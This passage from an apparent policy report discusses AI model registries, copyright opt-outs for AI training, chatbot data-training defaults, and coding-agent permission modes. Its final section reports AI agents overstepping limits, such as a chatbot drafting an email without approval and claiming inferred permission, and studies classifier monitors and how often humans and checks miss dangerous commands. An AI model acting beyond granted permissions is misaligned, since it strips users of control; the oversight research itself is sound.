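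A check could still work at the companies that host open models for others, since they are few and easy to find. It would do little about copies on private computers. If the registry suspended the model, criminals would keep their copies even after law-abiding businesses deleted theirs.

Buyer verification has its clearest advantage with foreign developers. New York may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or bank account in the United States, but it can enforce rules against that company's American customers. China already puts similar pressure on model suppliers by offering lighter registration for applications built on filed models.

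The advantage shrinks when customers are individuals. Hadfield's later version covers commercial purchasers, and McKernon and colleagues doubt that prosecuting members of the public would be a good use of resources. A foreign developer whose chatbot had millions of private users and no business customers would be under little pressure to register, unless the law treated the app stores that distribute the chatbot as commercial buyers. Some foreign developers might also give up the market rather than describe their training data to another country's government.

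### What the checks would cost

Making customers check that developers are registered would cost far more than registering the developers. If two million businesses each spent an hour a year checking, at $50 an hour, the total would be $100 million a year. Twelve developers with $20,000 of paperwork each would spend $240,000. The government would also have to tell the businesses about the duty, as FinCEN had to do with ownership reports. McKernon and colleagues suggest public education and a delay of 6 to 12 months before the duty starts.

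Buyers would also need to interpret a missing entry. The duty would apply only to models that qualify for the register, so if a buyer can't find a model, its developer may have failed to register it, or it may be too small to need registration. A hairdresser who uses a booking assistant can't tell which. McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to ask developers for a contractual guarantee. That would work for a phone maker, but the hairdresser would depend on the company that sold the booking software. It would be cheaper to put the duty only on businesses that resell models or build them into products, and to let their customers rely on those businesses.

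Checks can also make buyers too cautious. Since 1986, the United States has required employers to verify that new workers may legally work there. In 1990 GAO found that the duty had led to widespread discrimination, because some employers avoided applicants who looked or sounded foreign. Avoiding them could lower an employer's risk without more careful checks. Businesses buying AI could similarly choose only the best-known developers, and a small company would then lose sales even with a valid registration.

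The designers would also have to decide what happens if the registry's computer fails to answer. If buyers' software then treats the model as suspended, a registry outage stops every business that depends on a registered model. If the software treats the model as still registered, the off-switch fails whenever somebody blocks the connection. Many web browsers have taken the second approach, accepting a website's certificate when the server that would report its withdrawal did not respond. A buyer's software could instead store the last answer for a day, which would keep businesses running through short outages but delay a suspension by up to 24 hours.

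### A register that can shut firms out

McKernon and colleagues say their proposed registry should not include licensing requirements or mandatory standards, so a developer would only have to supply information. But if the government can suspend an entry for reasons other than missing or false information, and buyers must then stop using the model, the developer needs the government's continuing approval to sell. The registry would then work as a licence that officials grant automatically and can later withdraw.

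The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 makes this worry more than theoretical. With a registry, officials could have cut off American business customers without the company's cooperation. Developers also knew little about the standard they would have to meet afterwards. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported in July that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and even whether the scheme was truly voluntary were still unclear.

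A wrongful suspension could do great harm to a company that sells only one model. If the company earns $2 million a day and a court takes 60 days to overturn the decision, it would lose $120 million, and some of its customers would move to a competitor permanently. Customers would also be harmed if they relied on the model, such as a hospital that uses it to run its appointment system. The threat of suspension alone might persuade a developer to do what officials want on matters unrelated to safety.

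Supporters of the off-switch can reply that speed is its purpose. If a model is helping people attack power stations, 60 days of hearings would be far too long. The law could let officials suspend a model at once, but only on grounds listed in advance, and the suspension could lapse after perhaps 14 days unless a court extended it. Officials would then have to present evidence to keep the model off the market, and if they did nothing, its registration would take effect again.

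## Who has to object when AI is trained on people's work and data?

Registration laws require the developer to act first. European copyright law instead requires authors to act first, because a developer may copy their work to train a model unless they object. Chatbot users are in a similar position, since the largest providers may train on their conversations until the users change a setting.

### The European exception

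Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightholder reserves the use. According to the text reproduced by W3C, the web standards body, miners may also keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Article 3 separately permits research organisations to mine works for scientific research, and authors cannot opt out of this.

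Legislators wrote the article three years before ChatGPT's release, and some scholars doubted that it covered training. Advocate General Szpunar thought the point hypothetical in the case before the Court of Justice but addressed it anyway. He concluded that the exception generally permits training on protected works, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

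*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits set by the opinion. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection, and they must respect a valid objection. A Munich court went further in November 2025, holding that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the exception did not cover those stored copies.

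Bersh argues that requiring authors to object is a formality that breaches the Berne Convention. Szpunar's opinion considers a different international rule, the "three-step test", which allows exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm its owner. Szpunar concluded that training under Article 4 passes this test, but that does not settle the argument about formalities.

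### Which objections count?

Judges have disagreed about what counts as a "machine-readable" objection, the kind that Article 4 suggests for works online.

The best-known case involves LAION, a German nonprofit that compiled a dataset of billions of image links and captions, which developers have used to train image generators. In 2021 LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check that the caption matched. The agency's terms of use, written in plain English, prohibited automated downloading. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception. But Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?* explains that the court was inclined to treat plain English as machine-readable, depending on what software could do at the time.

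The appeal court disagreed in December 2025. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*, it could have decided the case on the research exception alone but also found the agency's objection invalid. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls this the first substantive ruling on machine-readable objections to AI training. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, summarises the court's test as whether automated systems can reliably find, interpret and apply the objection. Germany's highest civil court is now reviewing the case.

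Denmark's Eastern High Court also took a strict view in *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S*. In May 2026 it overturned an injunction because the website had put its objection in the text of its data and privacy policy. An appeal is pending. In 2024, an Amsterdam court rejected a Dutch newspaper group's objection because the group had blocked only certain named AI crawlers, not the defendant's.

Szpunar's opinion is more generous. According to Cornelißen, it accepts robots.txt, the file in which website owners list instructions for crawlers, and says that even terms of use may be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them. So the same sentence could be invalid in 2021 and valid in 2026, because language models can now detect a ban on training in a page of terms. That seems fair to developers, who should not have to obey what their software could not read. But an author who wrote the sentence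 in 2021 cannot tell when it became valid, and the developer is much better placed to know.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

Robots.txt, which dates from 1994, is a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, is supposed to read it first. Each group of rules names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should avoid. To keep OpenAI's training crawler off an entire site, the owner writes "User-agent: GPTBot" and, on the next line, "Disallow: /".

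In a robots.txt file, an asterisk in place of a crawler's name covers every crawler not named separately, including those of search engines. Owners who want people to find their site therefore tend to list AI crawlers one by one. When a new company starts crawling, the owner has to find out about its crawler and object again by adding it to the list.

specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that 13% of 668,523 websites in a September 2026 sample had adopted rules for AI crawlers. The rate is much higher in the sample that IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, uses. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* finds that 41.3% of sites block the crawler of Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive many developers train on. Restrictions spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study of large training datasets in which restrictions on AI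 crawlers covered almost nothing in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the text, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

Professional publishers object far more often than everyone else, which affects what remains available for training. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that about 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

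The owners of the 87% of sites without such rules have not necessarily agreed to anything. *Somesite I Used to Crawl* (2025), which surveyed 203 professional artists, found strong demand for tools like robots.txt but limited awareness of them. Many artists also couldn't have used robots.txt, because they show their work on platforms where only the company can edit the file.

Robots.txt cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* reviews earlier research, which found that the major AI companies' crawlers generally obey it, while AI bots as a whole obey only moderately, partly because some programs pretend to be a better-known crawler. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025) found that bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions. Site owners can also do little to check compliance. In 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries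 their traffic, reported complaints from customers who had both disallowed and blocked the crawlers of the AI search company Perplexity, and said their content still reached Perplexity's users. Cloudflare tested this with new websites and concluded that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers. Perplexity disputed the finding, and Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers.

### One signal for several companies

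On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced that they would honour a shared signal in robots.txt. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had proposed the signal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and Anthropic also supports it. Under his proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a site owner writes an ordinary group of rules under a reserved name that stands for AI training in general. That one entry covers every participating company, including any that join later.

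Site owners must take a new step to use the new signal, though. According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, a rule with an asterisk never counts as the signal, and neither does any other rule already in a site's file. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* explains that the company is keeping its existing crawler controls, so sites that use those lose nothing there. Microsoft is replacing an older method, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that sites relying on it will lose their objection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. An owner who used that method in 2024 and doesn't hear about the change will be back in the training pool.

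The companies have also given different dates for honouring the signal, and compliance is voluntary, as Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, points out. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, faults the announcements for leaving out the IETF's standards work, which began nearly two years earlier. Low Entropy's *AIPREF update* describes that work, which would let owners allow training, refuse it or state no preference. If an owner states no preference, the law still has to determine whether training is allowed, and in the EU it is.

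### Blocking by default

Cloudflare handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites. Requests to those sites pass through its computers first, so it can block crawlers, while robots.txt is only an instruction that crawlers can ignore. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare began asking new customers whether they allowed AI crawlers, and IT Europa reports that they would have to answer for every new domain at sign-up. According to Cloudflare (2025), customers could also have the company write their robots.txt, or block AI bots only on parts of their sites.

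By early December 2025, Cloudflare had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*. The total shows that many requests reached sites that refused them, but it is a weak measure of how many owners object, because a crawler that returns every hour adds to it each time.

A year later Cloudflare set a real default. For domains that join from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) blocks training crawlers and AI agents on pages that display advertising and lets search crawlers through. Owners can change these settings. If they do nothing, their pages with advertising are kept out of training, at least when crawler operators are honest about what their crawlers are for, but a hobbyist's blog without advertising can still be used.

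Crawlers that combine search and training are harder to refuse. In December 2025 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, complained that publishers could not refuse Google's AI uses without risking their place in its search results. By Cloudflare's count, Google saw 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI. Cloudflare's 2026 default treats a combined crawler as a training crawler, which puts pressure on companies to separate search from training.

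Blocking may also carry more legal weight than a request. If Szpunar is right that developers may not get around technical protection, a developer that evades Cloudflare's block has no lawful access, so Article 4 doesn't apply. The owner would then be protected without having reserved their rights.

### A register of objections

A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it, not to copies of the work elsewhere. If a fan posts a chapter of a novel on a forum, the robots.txt file on the novelist's own website has no effect there. A freelance journalist depends on the newspaper's robots.txt file.

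A central register would record objections for each work, perhaps identifying a book by its ISBN or a photograph by a digital fingerprint, and developers would check their data against the register. The European Commission has ordered a feasibility study. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed in 2025 that the EU's intellectual property office run such a register. No central register appears to be operating as of December 2026.

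A register of objections would be difficult to run because most photographs and blog posts have no identifier and some people enter works they don't own. The history of copyright renewal suggests that owners of valuable works would use it most. But one entry could replace many separate objections, and it would still apply to copies of the work.

The Commission is trying to agree on a list of accepted methods for objecting. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice already promise to follow robots.txt, and the list would add others. IPTC alone recommends thirteen techniques to publishers. De Champris (2026) reports in *Copyright & AI* that the first workshop in June ended in disagreement and that the Commission postponed the second. De Champris, who writes for a technology industry project, objects that the Commission excluded the industry's trade associations. De Champris also opposes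 labels embedded in files because they can be altered, often disappear when files are uploaded elsewhere and cannot reliably show who owns a file. That is a fair technical criticism, although robots.txt, which the industry prefers, cannot show ownership either.

### Britain drops its opt-out

In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception much like Europe's. According to LexBlog, the consultation set out four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences in all cases, allow data mining without an opt-out, or allow it with an opt-out and transparency rules. The government preferred the last.

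More than 10,000 people responded to the consultation, and just 3% backed the government's choice of an opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The 3% is no guide to public opinion, because people who answer consultations usually have strong opinions and campaigns by musicians and writers encouraged replies. But it does show that the people the opt-out was supposed to protect did not want it.

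The House of Lords tried to add protections for creators to a data bill, and the two Houses sent the bill back and forth. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) explains the compromise, which required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment of the options by 18 March 2026. On that day the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option". Currier's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) records that Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords' communications committee, said the opt-out would have been unworkable and unfair to individual rightsholders.

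Under existing law, copying protected works for commercial training in the UK still requires a licence, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), so an author who does nothing has not consented. But a developer can train in another country. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK.

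### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

American copyright law has no opt-out for AI training, and judges decide case by case whether training is fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

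The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* covers books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. Under an earlier order in the case, a book must have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and the U.S. Copyright Office must have registered it within five years of publication. The registration must also have come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

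Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) puts the number of pirated works at around seven million. Only 482,460, or about 7%, made the settlement's final list. Most of the rest were foreign works or works without an American registration. The libraries held duplicates, so seven million overstates the number of distinct books, but the order of magnitude is clear.

The condition follows from the statutory damages described earlier. For a registered book, a court can award at least $750 without proof of loss, and far more if the copying was wilful. The owner of an unregistered book would have to prove actual losses, which might be no more than the price of a copy. Authors whose books were unregistered kept their copyright and their right to sue, but had little to bargain with. Publishers often handle registration, so some authors probably missed out because their publishers hadn't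 registered their books.

Even registered authors could lose out. Currier (2026), in *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement*, quotes a report of one author's objection that the list counted each registration as one work, even when it covered several books. The judge overruled all 53 objections, according to Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*.

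The settlement also had two defaults. Owners of listed books were bound by it unless they opted out, and they were paid only if they filed a claim. Owners opted out for 1,802 works, or 0.37%. They filed claims for 440,490, or 91.3%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), which notes that fewer than one in ten people typically take part in such settlements. The payments, around $3,000 a work before fees, were large enough to justify filling in a form. Publishers could also claim for many books at once, so the share of individual authors who acted may be lower. The owners of the remaining 40,000 or so works did neither, so they gave up their legal claims and received nothing.

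### Conversations with chatbots

Websites and books are public, but people also type medical histories and draft contracts into chatbots. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all of them train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as companies with this default.

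Anthropic was the last well-known exception. According to MPG One's *Does Anthropic Train on Your Data?*, the company announced on 28 August 2025 that it would train on new and resumed chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless users switched this off. Existing users had until 8 October to choose. The notice had a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a training switch already set to on. Users had to respond, but as with cookie banners, the quickest response was the one the company wanted.

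AI companies usually don't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic does not train on chats from its Team and Enterprise plans, and Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* reports the same of Microsoft's Copilot for work accounts. Businesses have lawyers who read contracts, and they can switch providers, so they get this protection by default while individuals have to look for it. Individuals' options also depend on where they live. Tom's Guide found that Meta gives American users no simple way to opt out, while in the EU, where data protection law gives people a right to object, Meta provides a form.

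Opting out of training does not make a conversation private. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that every provider reserves the right to have people read chats, and that reviewed chats can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 and personalises them by default.

None of the large providers appears to publish the share of users who object, so the evidence is indirect. In a 2025 survey of German users commissioned by noyb, a privacy group that campaigns against Meta's policy, 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. Few iPhone users agreed to tracking when Apple made apps ask. If attitudes to chats are similar, most of the people whose conversations providers use would have refused, but people may see more benefit in a better chatbot than in targeted adverts.

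### Opt-in or opt-out?

Supporters of opt-out rely mainly on the cost of asking. If a developer had to spend $20 to find and ask each of 10 million people for their text, it would pay $200 million before anyone received a fee. If each person's text added only $5 to the model's value, the developer wouldn't ask, and even text that people would have given for free would go unused. Biga (2026) argues in *The Battle for Data* that opt-out avoids this while leaving owners in control, and that countries with tighter rules may end up without models that understand their own culture. Copyright would still apply to what a model produces. Meta funded the research, but that doesn't affect the point about costs.

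The argument for opt-in is that under opt-out the author has to pay the same $20. An illustrator who would lose $5 from training won't spend $20 to work out how to object, and one who has never heard of robots.txt won't object even if she stands to lose thousands of dollars. Mistakes are also harder to correct than in a pension plan, where an employee can change her contribution next month. An author who objects after training can keep her work out of the next model, but the developer is unlikely to retrain the current one. Opt-in would also work as a penalty default, because the developer knows what it has copied, while the author has to guess, and the developer would have to come forward and say what it wanted.

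Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, doubts that objecting gives authors bargaining power, though both sides tend to assume it does. Schrepel notes that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain with Google, although Szpunar's opinion depends on their being able to. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The TDM opt-out in the EU* (2025) calls the European rule "lose-lose" for the aims of good AI systems and fair pay for authors. If many authors object, developers lose good material, and an author who objects without finding a buyer still earns nothing. Some scholars would therefore let developers train on everything and make them pay into a fund for authors. Authors would no longer need to object, but they would also lose the right to refuse.

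The best default depends on how hard it is to ask permission. A music rights society can license millions of songs in one contract, so requiring permission for music is practical. Nobody can ask the people who wrote a billion anonymous forum posts, so opt-out makes more sense there, provided that one objection reaches every developer.

Chatbot providers can easily ask users for permission to train on their conversations. They know every account holder and can put the question on one screen, as Anthropic did. The switch could be off by default, or the screen could have neither answer preselected. Providers may object that too few people would agree, and that those who did would be unrepresentative. They could offer a discount to people who agree, which would also show how much users value their conversations.

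## What happens when users leave an AI agent's permissions as they found them?

A programmer who never opens a coding agent's settings accepts the vendor's decision about what the agent may do without asking. This can be riskier than leaving a chatbot's settings unchanged, which may let the provider train on private conversations. One wrong command from an agent can delete a database or publish a password.

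### Three ways to run a coding agent

Most coding agents offer three settings: ask the user before acting, let an automated check decide, or skip checks altogether.

In Claude Code, the ask-first setting is Manual mode, which lets the agent read the project's files but requires the user's approval for most edits and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The user can approve a single action or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind, which creates an "allow rule".

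According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode checks actions in a fixed order. The program applies the user's own rules first, then lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second AI model that reviews actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a quick first pass gives a yes or no, erring towards blocking, and a slower pass then reasons about whatever the first one flagged. If a user types "clean up old branches", meaning outdated copies of the code on their own machine, and the agent tries to delete branches on a server the whole team shares, the classifier should block the command because such a vague request doesn't authorise an irreversible deletion. The agent then receives the reason and looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the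 program goes back to asking the user.

The setting that skips checks, bypassPermissions, runs almost every command at once. Its command-line option is called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, offer similar permission choices but have different defaults. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the levels for GitHub Copilot, the agent built into VS Code. According to OpenAI's documentation in May 2026, Codex sent approval requests to the user by default.

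| Product | Ask first | Automated check | Skip checks | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Auto | bypassPermissions | Automated check since August 2026 |
| Codex | Default | Auto-review | Full Access | Ask first, as of May 2026 |
| Copilot in VS Code | Manual | Assisted | Allow all | Ask first, unless the employer sets another level |

Codex's ask-first setting interrupts users less than its name suggests. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit the project but not reach the internet, and asks only when it needs to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user without Auto-review, which reduced the interruptions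 to three.

Since June 2026, company administrators have been able to stop staff from skipping Copilot's permission prompts, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

An agent's permission settings do not always show what it will do. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. They found no way to set permissions for ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail without asking. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking even though its "Needs approval" setting was on, and said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner concluded that such products can appear to give users control while reducing the control they actually have.

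### Why users left the ask-first default

Until August 2026, Claude Code used Manual mode by default, but many users switched out of it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study Anthropic published in February, which found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Some of that rise may be because people who dislike handing over control probably stop using the product sooner.

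Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Stepping in works for a coding mistake the user can undo, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

By June, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing anything that runs in Python. About 62% had at some point skipped all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same problem in OpenAI's internal Codex traffic, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

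By these figures ask-first was a slippery default, even though no intermediary like a bank was persuading users to leave it. Users left largely because keeping it took time. Unlike an employee who keeps a 3% pension contribution, a programmer who keeps ask-first spends time on it every day. If the agent asks 100 times a day and each answer takes six seconds, that is ten minutes a day, while writing a broad allow rule takes perhaps one minute, once. The switching-cost model then predicts that nearly everyone will leave, including people who would prefer some protection.

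The vendor also writes the prompts. In recent versions of Claude Code, the prompt for a shell command includes an option to approve it and switch to auto mode, and the first choice under a finished plan is usually to approve it and continue in auto mode. Users therefore see an option to leave the default each time it annoys them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, although it stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computation.

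### Do people read what they approve?

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A careful reader would also approve most of them, because most requests are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. The two rates measure different things, since a plan is written in ordinary language and invites disagreement about the approach. Still, they suggest that the same people engage with plans and click through permission prompts.

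To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone, but testers would have had to review many commands by hand.

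Testers also caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester encountered only one such command, so these figures compare different people. Those who encountered it late may have differed in other ways, such as working faster.

The study's larger limits are that Anthropic designed it, paid for it and used it to justify a change to its own product, and that the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted. People protecting years of their own work would probably check more carefully. The commands were also unmistakably dangerous, which should have made the test easier for both people and the classifier, so 13.6% is low even allowing for some indifference.

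Anthropic's records of real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Here too the groups differ, because users may keep Manual mode for their riskiest work. Flagged sessions are also a poor guide to ordinary ones.

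Independent researchers have found similar habits by asking programmers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so attention varies with the stakes. These are self-reports, and respondents probably overstate their care.

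Developers who review their agent's code carefully do not reliably review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions, although the gap remained after adjusting for how much people used agents. The sample was not representative, and the survey cannot show what caused what.

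People supervise agents better when permission requests are few and plainly worded. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in everyday words, the session lasted about eleven minutes, and more than a third of the requests exceeded the task, so participants had reason to stay alert. Their mistakes were also milder. Nearly all let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

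Another group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". In 114 of 140 cases they chose "ask", which put off the decision until a request came. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of overreach, the worst result of the three designs.

Bad approvals also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not tell the user what the command would do. Because the study covers only reported accidents, it cannot show how often agents cause them.

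### The switch in August 2026

Anthropic cited the evidence on prompts as its reason for making auto mode the default in August. Users who had already chosen another mode were asked once whether to switch. Users who had never chosen a mode saw a notice instead, and had to change the setting themselves if they objected.

Large organisations had more time than individuals, who had one week between the announcement and the switch. Administrators at large organisations could review the change while auto mode was still opt-in for them, and Anthropic promised to notify enterprise administrators before the default applied. Organisations set up for American health privacy law still start in Manual mode. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also be the default for most of its Claude apps, whose users include many people who have never written code.

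Whether the new default protects users better depends on how they would have behaved under the old one. For users who approved everything, a classifier that catches most dangerous commands is a clear gain. For careful reviewers, it may be a loss, as Anthropic acknowledged. In an early test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. As a rough calculation, suppose careful reviewers catch 95% of dangerous commands, everybody else catches 13.6%, and the classifier catches 83%. The old ask-first default would then catch more in total only if at least 85% of users were careful. The surveys suggest that the true share is far lower.

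Careful users can also return to Manual mode with a keystroke, and careless users would not have become careful under the old default. This is a good argument for the new default, but it relies on figures from the company that benefits. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment with programmers working on their own projects.

Users will probably stay in auto mode more than they did in ask-first mode, because staying takes no effort. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 of its employees' real actions, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of them. Users who are rarely interrupted have little reason to look for the setting. If the classifier got worse, most users would find out only after an accident.

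### Rules that rely on human approval

Lawmakers often respond to worries about autonomous software by requiring a person in charge. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and it mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category. But any rule requiring human oversight faces the problem seen with permission prompts, since a company can have a person approve every action and still have almost no oversight.

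Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests a month, of which 10 are dangerous. Reviewing all 10,000 at six seconds each takes staff nearly 17 hours. If they perform like Anthropic's testers, they stop one or two of the dangerous requests. An automated check that catches 89% of dangerous requests stops about nine. If the check also sends 100 doubtful cases to staff, they can spend ten minutes on each in the same 17 hours, which is enough time to find out what the command does.

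This arrangement has two weaknesses. Staff never see a dangerous request that the check classifies as safe, so somebody should also inspect a random sample of what it approved. People may also approve the dangerous requests that do reach them. In Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to participants in a third group, who approved 46% of them.

A better rule would set a standard for how well people review requests, without regulating the number of approvals. Anthropic's method suggests testing this by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and recording who refuses it. Airport scanners already test screeners this way by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. An inspector could ask a company what share of the planted requests its reviewers refuse, much as auditors of hiring software ask for selection rates.

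Regulators could also require approval for fewer, more important decisions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic likewise advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Plans are another natural place for human approval, since users already push back on them.

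### Who answers when nobody chose the setting?

Suppose a programmer never opens an AI agent's settings, so the agent starts in auto mode and wipes an online shop's customer order records. A customer who loses money would sue the shop, regardless of the agent's mode. Courts have tended to reject companies' attempts to blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

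The harder dispute is between the shop and the vendor. Under ask-first, the vendor could say that the programmer had approved the command. In auto mode, the vendor's classifier approved it, and the vendor had made that mode the default. The vendor also knows how often its check fails and can improve it for every user. But the shop chose the task, knew which records mattered and could have kept backups. It had also received notice of the new default and could easily have changed it. Contracts for business software usually settle the matter in advance by capping what the vendor owes.

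Consumers in the EU will have another route to compensation under a revised product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product whose maker can be liable without negligence. It covers the destruction of data, but not data used professionally. A hobbyist whose agent erased the family photographs might recover the cost of restoring them, but a software firm that lost its customer database could not use the directive. The hobbyist would still have to show that the product was defective, and the vendor might reply that its check misses one dangerous command in nine while the average person misses far more.

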